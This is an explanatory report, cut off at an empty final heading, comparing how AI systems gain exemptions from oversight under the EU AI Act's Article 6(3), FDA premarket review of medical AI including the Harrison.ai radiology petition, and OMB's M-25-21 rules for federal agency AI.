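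Some background checks on job applicants clearly do not qualify for an exemption. The European Commission describes a system that combines employment history, credit data and online activity into a rating of low, medium or high risk. Employers may move "high risk" applicants down the list before anyone reads their files, so the system influences who gets the job. Because it also profiles applicants, changing the surrounding process would not make it exempt while the rating remains. A program that only checks whether an applicant's bar membership number is genuine, and answers "confirmed" or "not confirmed", does qualify because it performs a narrow procedural task.

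Grouping people by personal details such as age or height is not profiling if it involves no prediction or judgement about them. The visa program automatically processes a great deal of personal data, which meets two of the three elements of profiling, so it stays exempt only because it does not evaluate anyone. Labelling documents "useful" is arguably a judgement about the documents rather than the applicant, but labelling statements "doubtful" would come much closer to judging the applicant's reliability.

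### The written assessment and registration

Before selling the program, the supplier must put its assessment in writing. The draft guidelines ask for four things, which in this case might read as follows:

- **Purpose:** the program scans, indexes and files documents in visa applications and marks exact duplicates.
- **Why Annex III covers it:** it helps a public authority examine visa applications.
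- **Which condition it meets:** it performs a narrow procedural task, because the folders are fixed and it does not rank, hide or judge documents.
- **Why it is not profiling:** it uses personal data but does not evaluate any applicant.

None of the four calls for test results. The supplier keeps the document and hands it over if an authority asks.

The supplier then registers the program in the EU database. Legislators argued over whether to drop this requirement, but kept it in 2026. The European Commission encourages buyers to check the database to confirm that a product's provider has claimed an exemption. This is less helpful for the visa program, because Article 49 of the Act places migration and border control systems in a secure section that the public cannot see.

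Once registered, the supplier is free of the main duties for high-risk systems, and so is the visa office. If the supplier later wants to add the "useful" label, it needs to revisit the assessment first. The draft doesn't set a date for renewing the assessment, so a supplier that forgets to revisit it will still have a document that looks valid.

### How often the answer is unclear

appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to measure the uncertainty in 2023. It classified 106 AI systems used by companies under the law as it then stood in draft. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not tell for the remaining 40%. The true high-risk share of its sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The impact assessment behind the original proposal had assumed 5% to 15%.

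These figures are out of date because they were collected before legislators settled the four conditions, and the sample was not a random selection of AI systems. The conditions have since given providers more to interpret, while the draft guidelines have clarified many points that would have been unclear in 2023. Together, these changes could have made the rules easier or harder to apply.

Some examples in the draft guidelines are hard to reconcile. The guidelines exempt a program that organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but they class as high-risk a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, searches an agency's CVs and other sources, and produces a shortlist. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use. The line therefore falls somewhere between searching CVs and shortlisting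 candidates, and many recruitment products do both. The draft also describes the exempt CV program as performing a narrow procedural task while citing the provision on preparatory tasks. Either condition would be enough for an exemption, so the error doesn't change the result, but it shows how easily the categories are confused.

A provider in doubt can ask the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a national authority. The EU database will eventually show how many exemptions providers claim, but it will not include the providers that decided Annex III did not cover them.

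### How an authority overturns a claim

Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, evaluate an exempt system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk. The authority checks the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the guidelines. If the system does not qualify for the exemption, the authority requires the provider to meet the high-risk duties and can set a deadline. The provider must correct the system everywhere in the EU. If it does not, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules can also be fined.

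Because there is no separate risk test, the authority can overturn the visa program's exemption just by showing that the program applies the "useful" label. An inspector does not have to find an applicant who lost a visa because of the label.

Authorities have a harder time finding a reason to investigate an exempt system. When a high-risk system helps make a decision about someone, the deployer usually has to tell that person. The high-risk rules don't require this for an exempt system, so a visa applicant may not know that one was used, and is unlikely to alert the authority by complaining.

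The 2026 amendments, passed by the European Parliament and Council, let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. A regulator investigating complaints about a visa office could request the supplier's written assessment this way, but only if it knew which supplier to ask about.

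The amendments also changed who enforces the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, if a model developer sold its own recruitment assistant, the AI Office would judge its claim to an exemption. National authorities would normally judge the same claim from a company that built its assistant on someone else's model.

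The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and bring in outside experts. A national authority that suspects one of these systems must refer it to the Office with reasons, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches, which could give other providers clearer precedents than the guidelines do.

### When the rules begin

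The main duties for uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay also covers the classification rules, including Article 6(3) and the written assessment. Providers can prepare their exemption claims now, but they don't need an exemption yet because the high-risk classification doesn't yet apply.

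Older systems get a more generous exemption than any in Article 6(3). If a provider puts a system on the market before the high-risk rules begin, they will apply only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. The background-check program, for example, does not qualify under Article 6(3) because it profiles people. But if its maker starts selling it to private employers in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, with no written assessment or registration.

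Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A visa program with the "useful" label that was already on sale in November 2027 would therefore have until that date, 32 months after the rules begin for new systems. For private buyers, the importance of the grace period will depend on what counts as a significant change. Suppliers of AI software often replace the underlying model, and if that counts, few products will keep the grace period for long.

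### Who should judge the claim

The main arguments for letting providers assess their own systems are speed and proportionality. The supplier of the visa program knows what the program does and can write the assessment in an afternoon. If it needed approval first, it would have to wait in a queue with suppliers of interview schedulers and duplicate detectors from across the EU. A reviewer who spent two days on each claim would review about 110 a year, and would spend most of that time on claims that nobody seriously disputes.

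The queue is a realistic worry, given the EU's record on deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the bodies writing technical standards for high-risk AI missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026. National authorities were also slow to start work, so a system of prior approval would have depended on institutions that did not yet exist.

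The case against letting providers claim exemptions themselves is that they save money by doing so, while other people bear any harm from a wrong claim. This incentive can sway even an honest provider, because in doubtful cases there is usually a reasonable argument for exemption.

appliedAI's old figures give a sense of how much turns on the doubtful cases. If the providers of all the unclear systems in its sample had claimed exemptions, about 19 of the 106 systems would have been under the high-risk rules. If none had, the number would have been about 61. Under self-assessment, the providers decide where in that range the result falls, unless an authority steps in.

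The argument for speed is strong for software like the indexing program, because a misfiled passport scan is easy to spot and a false description of the product is easy to disprove. It is much weaker for translation in asylum cases, where the user cannot see the mistakes. The Act applies the same procedure to both, though speed does not require treating them alike.

Some options fall between self-assessment and full approval. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers notify an authority of their exemption claims and that the authority have three months to object. A lighter version would require providers only to send in the written assessment they already have to prepare. This would add almost no work for them, and the authority could read the assessments about asylum and recruitment first. The main objection is that providers might present an unanswered filing as official approval,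 so the rule would have to state that the lack of a reply does not confirm the exemption.

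## Exempting medical AI from review before sale

In the United States, a company usually must send the FDA a premarket notification and wait for an answer before selling a new medical AI product, whereas the supplier of the visa program in Europe can write its own assessment and start selling. The notification is called a 510(k), after a section of the device law. In it, the company names a similar device that is already lawfully on the market and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent", meaning that the two have the same intended use and that any difference in technology raises no new kind of safety question. The maker of a program that marks broken bones on X-rays might name an older fracture program and submit a study in which doctors read the same images with and without the software. If the FDA agrees that the devices are substantially equivalent, it "clears" the new one for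 sale.

Most device types that need a 510(k) are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Class I includes simple products such as examination gloves. Class III includes products such as pacemakers, which need a more extensive review called premarket approval. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, compared the two reviews in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, a January 2021 proposal. According to older FDA figures, the agency's staff spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) and 1,200 on a premarket approval. For companies, HHS cited an estimate of $100,000 to prepare and submit a 510(k), and of $250,000 to $4 million for the clinical study behind one kind of diagnostic test.

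### Three ways around the review

The first route is the exclusion for certain software that Congress wrote into the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016. One kind of excluded software is clinical decision support, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers in detail. It helps a doctor or nurse decide what to do for a patient. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), two law firms' summaries, the exclusion covers software that meets four conditions:

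- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or advises a health professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional check the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads a patient's chart, suggests a blood thinner and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion could meet all four conditions. Under the last condition, the doctor does the checking instead of the FDA, which works if the doctor has the time and knowledge to do it. A program that reads CT scans fails the first condition, even if it shows the basis for its results. Most medical AI therefore can't qualify for this exemption, since more than 75% of the roughly 1,000 algorithms the FDA has cleared are for radiology, according to a letter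 from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026).

Under section 510(m), the FDA can also exempt a whole type of class II device if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure its safety and effectiveness. It exempted about a thousand types this way in 2017. Anyone may petition for an exemption, and a Federal Register notice (2025) sets out the timetable. The FDA must publish the request, take comments for 60 days and announce a decision within 120 days of publication. If it has not responded within 180 days of receiving the petition, the law treats the petition as granted and every product of that type becomes exempt, whereas a product awaiting a late 510(k) decision stays off the market.

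The third route is enforcement discretion, in which the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on a product. HHS and the FDA stressed in a Federal Register notice (2021) that the agency can still act against such a product.

### How the FDA decides which types to exempt

Since 1998 the FDA has generally considered four factors before exempting a class II device type. These factors suit simple equipment much better than AI, as a comparison with the electronic stethoscope shows.

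| Factor | Stethoscope that only amplifies and filters sound | Software that marks possible tumours |
|---|---|---|
| No significant history of false claims or inherent risks | Long ordinary use | Few studies after sale, so problems may have gone unseen |
| Well-established features make it safe and effective | Volume and clarity of sound | Accuracy varies with the scanner, the patients and the disease |
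| Users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change would not materially raise the risk | The doctor hears the fault | The output for a missed tumour looks like the output for a healthy scan |
| Changes are unlikely to alter the device's classification | Little to change | An update could let it work without a radiologist |

The first two factors also concern a device type's past, but an exemption applies to future devices of that type. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, objects in *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) that a good record for one company's device does not show that the next company's will be as good. This matters little for stethoscopes, because any competent manufacturer can copy a good one. But a company that builds a tumour detector has to train it on its own data, so two detectors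 may have little in common beyond the job they do.

The FDA's regulations also limit every exemption it grants. The maker of an exempt type must still file a 510(k) if its product has a different intended use from others of that type, for example if patients will use it at home when previously only professionals did. It must also file if the product works by a different fundamental technology, as when a surgical instrument cuts with a laser instead of a blade. The FDA can also limit an exemption to part of a type. In 2020 it exempted certain optical systems that record a patient's movements, but only those that need a prescription.

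The technology limit is hard to apply to AI. Suppose a company replaces a small network trained to find one disease with a general model that can describe any scan. The screen looks the same and the intended use may not have changed, but the new program can fail in ways the old one could not. The regulation does not settle whether this is a different fundamental technology, and the company would be the first to decide.

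### The 2021 attempt to exempt 83 device types

On 15 January 2021, five days before the end of President Trump's first term, HHS proposed to exempt 83 class II device types and one unclassified type. The list ranged from surgical hoods to home ventilators and included at least ten types of radiology software, such as programs that look for disease on chest X-rays and lung CT scans, rate lesions for signs of cancer, detect fractures, and move urgent scans up the queue.

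HHS based the proposal on the number of reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, over the ten years to November 2020. Five of the six product codes that Harrison.ai would later ask the FDA to exempt had no reports, and the sixth had one, about a malfunction. HHS concluded that review was no longer necessary. It estimated that exempting these types, and seven types of class I glove, would save companies between $9.1 million and $364 million if one new product entered each market. HHS thus estimated the cost of oversight, C in the cost test described earlier, and used the absence of reports as its estimate of the test's other terms.

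The department also thought it had a natural experiment, because the FDA had relaxed its review of many devices during the pandemic and HHS could compare reports from before and after. But for imaging devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*, the FDA had only let companies modify products it had already cleared. The comparison therefore could not show what happens when companies sell imaging software the FDA has never reviewed.

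HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal on 16 April 2021, under the new administration. They found no evidence that HHS had consulted the FDA before publishing it. HHS had not considered the four factors or suggested any limits on the exemptions, and some entries in its list paired a product with the wrong code. It had also proposed exempting 50 of the types because they had no reports of deaths, but it had not considered reports of injuries, and one of those types had 52.

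Electronic stethoscopes were on the 2021 list too, without the bar on algorithms that the FDA added in its 2026 proposal.

### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

A problem appears in MAUDE only if somebody notices it, connects it with the device and reports it. HHS and the FDA noted in their withdrawal that many events go unreported, that nobody verifies whether the device caused the problem, and that the database does not show how often people use each device. A device type with no reports may therefore be safe, or it may have had few buyers.

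Errors by radiology AI are especially likely to go unrecorded. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, told the FDA that when radiologists disagree with the software, they usually put their own conclusion in the patient's report and move on to the next scan. If the radiologist and the software both miss the same tumour, there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

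An example with invented numbers shows how little a year without reports can tell us about a program's safety. Suppose a program misses 500 visible tumours a year. Radiologists spot 400 of them anyway and report none of the misses to the FDA. The other 100 patients go home undiagnosed. Ten later learn that the tumour was visible on the earlier scan, and one such case in 50 leads to a report. The FDA would then receive one report every five years on average, and the chance of a year with none would be 82%. If the program missed only 50 tumours a year and the other rates stayed the same, the chance would be 98%. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to have bought either program could, after a year without reports, be only 54% confident of having the safer one.

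Ten years without reports would raise that confidence to 86%, but the FDA authorised the first triage program only in February 2018, less than three years before HHS's search ended. Over that period, the same calculation gives about 62%, and less if few hospitals had bought the software.

A database of this kind can miss problems like those with older software for reading mammograms. The National Center for Health Research notes that clinics adopted the software widely before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. Later studies found that it led to more recalls and false alarms without a clear reduction in deaths. A woman who returns for a second scan and learns that she is healthy has little reason to file a report about a device. Researchers found the problem by comparing results from clinics that used the software with results from clinics that did not. The FDA had reviewed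 the software before it went on sale, so review can miss such problems too.

### The Harrison.ai petition

Harrison.ai, a company that makes software for reading X-rays and CT scans, asked for a narrower exemption in October 2025. Its petition covered four types of radiology software, all of which had been on the 2021 list:

- detection software, which marks possible findings on an image
- diagnostic software, which assesses a lesion that the doctor has already found
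- software that does both
- triage software, which alerts staff to scans that look urgent

The petition would have exempted a company's later products once the company had a single 510(k) clearance. A clearance for triage software would exempt only later triage software, but a clearance for any of the other three types would exempt later products of all three. In exchange, Harrison.ai explained in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* (2025), a company would have to monitor each exempt product after sale, disclose more about it and train users. The rules on manufacturing quality, complaints and recalls would still apply. The affected product codes accounted for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

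A company with one cleared program for broken bones could therefore have sold its next program, for lung cancer, without a review.

Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients were missing out. Its petition described an "innovation gap" with Europe, as Liz Carey reported in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, and said that companies often offer a cut-down product in the United States because each added use is so costly to clear. For example, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) reports that the company's own software checks a scan for more than 100 findings at once, while its nine US clearances cover 13. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. A chest X-ray taken at night may wait hours for a reader, and software could flag a collapsed lung in the meantime.

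This argument is serious because a patient whose X-ray waited until morning does not know that a program sold in Sydney would have flagged it. But the longer list of findings abroad shows only that more software is available there. To show that American patients are worse off, Harrison.ai would need evidence that hospitals using the fuller version catch more disease without too many false alarms.

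The FDA published the petition on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February. It received 48 comments by Harrison.ai's count, and most opposed the exemption. The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. If the FDA had taken three weeks longer, the exemption would have taken effect by default.

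### Why the FDA refused

The FDA's 16-page letter began by distinguishing between judging a device and judging its maker. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA wrote that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the methods used to develop the device. Even a proficient company may have to start again for its next product, with scans that represent the new group of patients and a new way to establish the right answer for each scan. A panel of radiologists might establish those answers for a fracture program, while a cancer program might need biopsies.

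The FDA also rejected the idea that three of the four types are similar enough for a clearance in one to count towards the others. Detection software is tested on whether it finds the lesion, while diagnostic software is tested on whether it gives the right score to a lesion that somebody has already pointed out. A program could do well at one task and badly at the other.

To show that experience was not enough, the FDA looked at all the devices it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every submission on hold, each time partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many came from companies that already had authorisation for similar software.

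Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from this figure, arguing that if every company fails at first, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. It objects in particular to the expensive studies in which many doctors each read many scans with and without the software, and would prefer to test the software alone.

The figure cannot settle the dispute, because it counts the holds but not their effects. The reviews protected patients if companies typically responded by correcting inflated accuracy claims or dropping a use that did not work, but mostly caused delay if companies typically sent in an extra table and changed nothing. Harrison.ai points out that the FDA does not systematically record when companies narrow a product in response to its questions. Such a record would be useful whichever side is right, because it would show how much the reviews change. The figure does support the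 FDA's position on the narrower question of whether one clearance should excuse a company from later reviews. Even experienced companies could not tell in advance what evidence would be sufficient, and the exemption would have left that decision to them.

On the third of the 1998 factors, the petition argued that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that nobody may know the truth about a particular patient until after a misdiagnosis. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The school's ranking program had the same problem.

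Routine testing is a better safeguard than visual examination. A hospital could keep 500 old scans with known diagnoses and run them through the software after every update. But the American College of Radiology says that practices receive no dedicated payment for such checks, and that smaller practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. The test would also miss any decline that doesn't show up on old scans, such as one caused by a new scanner.

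The FDA's last major objection was to the plan for monitoring devices after sale. Each company would have assessed the risks of its own device and decided what monitoring they warranted, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate the plans. The FDA might not have discovered a weak plan until an inspection. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the FDA argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant it.

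### Could a narrower exemption work?

The American College of Radiology listed conditions that would make an exemption safer, rather than simply asking the FDA to refuse one. Some of these conditions directly address the FDA's objections. A company's earlier clearance would have to cover the same type of software and a similar kind of image. A company with clearance for chest CT software could use the exemption for abdominal CT, but one with clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays could not use it for CT, which produces three-dimensional images. A clearance for a narrow program would not extend to a product built on a general-purpose model, unless that product did a similarly specific task.

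These limits would also prevent abuse. The college worried that companies might submit an easy product for "strategic" reasons, just to get the clearance that would exempt their harder ones.

To address the monitoring problem, the college proposed that companies keep their test evidence in a confidential file that the FDA could open without an inspection. Hospitals that bought an exempt product would have to send results to an independent national registry, which could be used to compare the software's performance across sites. The registry could reveal failures that never reach MAUDE, because it would not depend on busy radiologists choosing to report them. But it would reveal them only after hospitals had used the software on patients, so it would only partly make up for the lost review.

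RSNA opposed any such exemption and preferred to strengthen an existing FDA tool, the predetermined change control plan. Under such a plan, a company describes its intended updates and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can make them without a new 510(k) each time. The FDA also recommended these plans to Harrison.ai. These plans avoid the petition's main weakness, since the FDA sees the plan before the changes happen. Harrison.ai replied that they do not solve its problem, because it would still need the same evidence to clear a program with 100 findings in the first place.

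### What the FDA stopped reviewing in January 2026

While Harrison.ai's petition was still open for comment, the FDA relaxed its rules for other software without any petition. On 6 January 2026 it replaced its guidance on clinical decision support and on general wellness products, and Commissioner Marty Makary announced the changes at the CES technology show, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*. The FDA did not seek public comment first, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

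The change to decision support concerned software that gives a single answer. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA held that software had to offer a list of options to qualify for the Cures Act exclusion. Critics said this forced developers, in the words of the law firm Frier Levitt, "to build artificial choice into tools" even when medical guidelines supported only one treatment. The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions.

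The critics had a point, since adding bad options to a list does not make a doctor think harder. But the new wording has a weakness, because it lets the developer decide whether only one option is appropriate. For a patient with a simple infection, the guideline may recommend only one antibiotic, but for an 80-year-old with kidney disease and four other prescriptions, a program that shows one drug may hide a choice the doctor ought to make.

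The FDA also deleted a line saying that excluded software must not support time-critical decisions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that readers who took this as permission to sell emergency software without review are mistaken, because several examples in the new guidance still treat software for time-critical situations as a device. This fits the Cures Act's fourth condition, since a doctor with two minutes to treat a stroke cannot review the basis for a recommendation.

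The wellness guidance made a larger change. The Cures Act excludes software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle if it has nothing to do with disease. The FDA uses enforcement discretion for low-risk wellness hardware, and for software that links healthy habits to a chronic condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. Until January 2026, the FDA treated any product that measured blood pressure as a medical device because blood pressure is linked to hypertension. In July 2025, it sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure feature. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that under the new guidance, a wearable can display blood pressure beside sleep and pulse data and still count as a wellness product if it does not refer to a disease. A wearable that estimates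 blood glucose to show the effects of food can also qualify if its maker warns people with diabetes not to use it.

The exemption depends on what the company claims about the reading, but wearers can be harmed by relying on it whatever the company claims. Someone whose wristband reads too low, for example, may see a normal blood pressure and skip a check-up. To address this, the FDA requires "validated values", according to the guidance quoted in RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*. But companies don't have to submit wellness products to the FDA, so it will not see the validation before sale. The law firm Honigman points out in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that belonging to the wellness category does not show that a product is safe or effective.

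The FDA had been under pressure for years to change its decision support guidance. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington says that critics of the 2022 version included the current chairman of the Senate health committee, who argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. The FDA rejected a citizen petition against that version in January 2025, but a year later it loosened some of the positions it had "staunchly defended" in the denial, according to the National Law Review. The FDA may therefore still change its position after refusing a petition, and a change made through guidance does not have to pass the test that defeated Harrison.ai, which is whether review is necessary to assure safety and effectiveness.

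On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. On 29 January it issued a new version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) to replace the one from three weeks before, so commentaries from early January describe the old version.

Companies that rely on guidance have less security than those with an exemption under section 510(m). According to Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, the FDA stepped back from the position in its WHOOP letter within six months, and a later commissioner could return to it just as quickly. By then, millions of people might own wristbands that measure blood pressure, and the FDA would have no list of the models to check.

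## Exempting and waiving rules for AI used by US federal agencies

Most US federal agencies must publish a list of the AI they use, whereas the FDA has no list of the wristbands it has stopped reviewing. Each entry in an agency's list should show whether the agency considers the use "high-impact", so outsiders can see many of the exemptions that agencies grant themselves. The rules come from M-25-21, the memorandum that Vought issued in April 2025 as head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

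An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. It must test the AI before use and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk. Once the AI is running, the agency must monitor it, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals to the people affected where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. If the agency can't follow all seven practices, it must stop using the AI or find an exemption.

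### Rebuttals, waivers and pilots

Vought listed 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants, detecting fraud against government services, and translating when the result directly informs an agency's decision. (The European Commission's draft guidelines take nearly the opposite view of translation.)

An agency can rebut the presumption that a listed use is high-impact by determining that the use does not meet the definition. An official puts the reasons in writing and notifies the chief AI officer, who does not have to approve the determination but can overturn it at any time. OMB receives the document only if it asks.

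The list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and the usual rebuttal is that the AI is not a principal basis. An official could decide for the same reason that a use was never on the list, in which case the memorandum requires no written rebuttal. Providers in Europe can do the same by deciding that Annex III does not cover their product.

An AI use that receives a waiver is still labelled high-impact. The chief AI officer must base the waiver on a risk assessment of that particular system in its setting, and must reassess the waiver if the setting changes significantly. Pilot programmes are exempt from all seven practices if they meet certain conditions, although agencies should still follow the practices "where practicable".

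| Route | What the agency must establish | What OMB receives | What the public should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | The AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | The written reasons, on request | A summary of the determination and its justification |
| Waiver | The practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | A report within 30 days, with the scope, justification and evidence | A summary of the waiver and its justification |
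| Pilot | Limited scale and duration, certification by the chief AI officer, and a choice for participants where possible | An entry in the inventory | An entry marked as a pilot |

Of the three, a rebuttal gives an agency the most relief for the effort it requires. It exempts the AI from all seven practices at once and, unlike a waiver, needs no yearly renewal. An agency that doubts it can finish an impact assessment in time therefore has a reason to look first at whether the AI is a "principal basis" for any decision or action.

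The rules for publishing rebuttal determinations are also weaker in practice than those for waivers. Vought required a public summary of every determination and waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* gives a deadline and instructions for publishing waivers, but has no matching instructions for determinations. Agencies must count even a secret use if it has a waiver. On the inventory form, agencies state whether each use is high-impact, but they answer the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses they report as high-impact.

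### What the inventory leaves out

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their AI uses, and other agencies leave AI in national security systems off their lists. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices. The Department of Defense must follow those practices for high-impact AI outside national security systems, but the public has no list of its AI uses with which to check whether it does.

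Agencies also leave out AI they use for basic or applied research. This exclusion does not apply if the aim is to build a tool for the agency, if the agency has approved moving the AI into its operations, or if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. "Significantly influence" is a wider test than the "principal basis" test for high-impact AI, so an agency could have to list a research tool that is not high-impact.

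Common office uses, such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings and writing code, can go into one collective entry unless they are high-impact. An agency may withhold an entry from the public version for reasons found in freedom of information law, but not to avoid embarrassment. OMB tells agencies to include a use if they are unsure whether they should.

### What counts as a "principal basis"

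Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses a Palantir tool called ELITE to extract information from records such as warrants and criminal histories. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, DHS presumed the tool to be high-impact, then decided it was not. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, which are not a principal basis for decisions about individuals.

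Officers use an address to decide where to go, even though it does not determine whom they arrest. If the tool extracts an old address, they may arrive at the home of a family that has nothing to do with the case. Whether the address is a "principal basis" for that visit depends on what the officers check before they leave, which the inventory entry does not specify.

Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, objected that high-impact AI usually informs a person who makes the final decision, so it can be very hard to tell whether its output was a principal basis for the decision. She suggested that asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at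 all would be much easier.

Her test would be easier to apply, but it would cover far more tools. These would include the search function an officer uses to find a file and the software that transcribes an interview, since both are part of the process. If every such tool needed an impact assessment and an independent reviewer, agencies would have less time to review the tools that score people. Vought's memorandum allows for this in a footnote, which says that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result.

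The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, gives the fullest defence of the narrow reading. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises that using AI to screen résumés, recommend rejections or rank candidates is typically not high-impact under certain conditions. OPM consulted OMB on this reading, but each agency remains responsible for its own determinations.

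OPM's test for whether an AI use is high-impact is what "in fact supplies the justification" for the decision, so a human signature alone is not enough to avoid that label. An official must review the whole application, reach an independent conclusion and justify it from the applicant's own documents. A score must be traceable to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's answers. If officials merely approve what the AI produces, or repeat its reasons without checking them, the use is high-impact and the agency must apply the minimum practices.

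OPM's test is a better measure of influence than asking who makes the final decision. But an exemption under it is sound only where officials keep doing much of the work that the AI might have saved, which can defeat the purpose of buying the software. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to review each application. Reading them all takes 50 hours. If the official reads only the 30 that the AI ranks highest, the work takes five hours, but the other 270 people lose the job because of their rank, which makes the use high-impact under OPM's test.

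Agencies may not have the staff for that. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents generally, not hiring. Instead of keeping a human in the loop, he wants to restrict the agents' access and monitor them continuously. That might be a reasonable way to run them, but an agency that did so could not base a rebuttal on independent human review.

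Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed OPM's clear instructions but objected to its view of applicant evaluations. He told FedScoop that a summary or recommendation will probably have a large influence on who gets hired, yet nobody would have to apply the minimum practices to it. OPM had already said that other law still applies. For example, agencies must check before and during use that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly and that applicants can ask for reconsideration. These checks partly overlap with the minimum practices, but they don't include an impact assessment by someone independent of the project.

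The European Commission would not accept OPM's reasoning for software that ranks job applicants by their personal qualities, because the AI Act's bar on profiling applies no matter how carefully a person reviews the results.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

Before 2025, the phrase "principal basis" already appeared in the Biden administration's definition of "rights-impacting" AI, as Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?*. OMB had set out that definition in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum also known as M-24-10. But the 2024 rules also used a wider phrase. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies reported that year on uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. ELITE might well have met that test,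 because an address influences where officers go even if other evidence justifies the visit.

M-25-21 merged the earlier "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one. It kept testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight. Langevin identifies several protections that it weakened or dropped:

- The 2024 memorandum required public notice in plain language, while the new one relies on consultation and feedback.
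- People affected by rights-impacting AI could previously opt out in some cases. They now have appeals, but the opt-out applies only to pilots.
- The chief AI officer or an advisory board used to carry out the independent review. Any reviewer in the agency who was not involved in development can now do it.

The exemption for pilots is new. It makes sense for a small trial, since an agency may need to run one to find out whether a tool works, but it sets no numerical limits for "limited scale" or "limited duration".

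### The 2025 inventory

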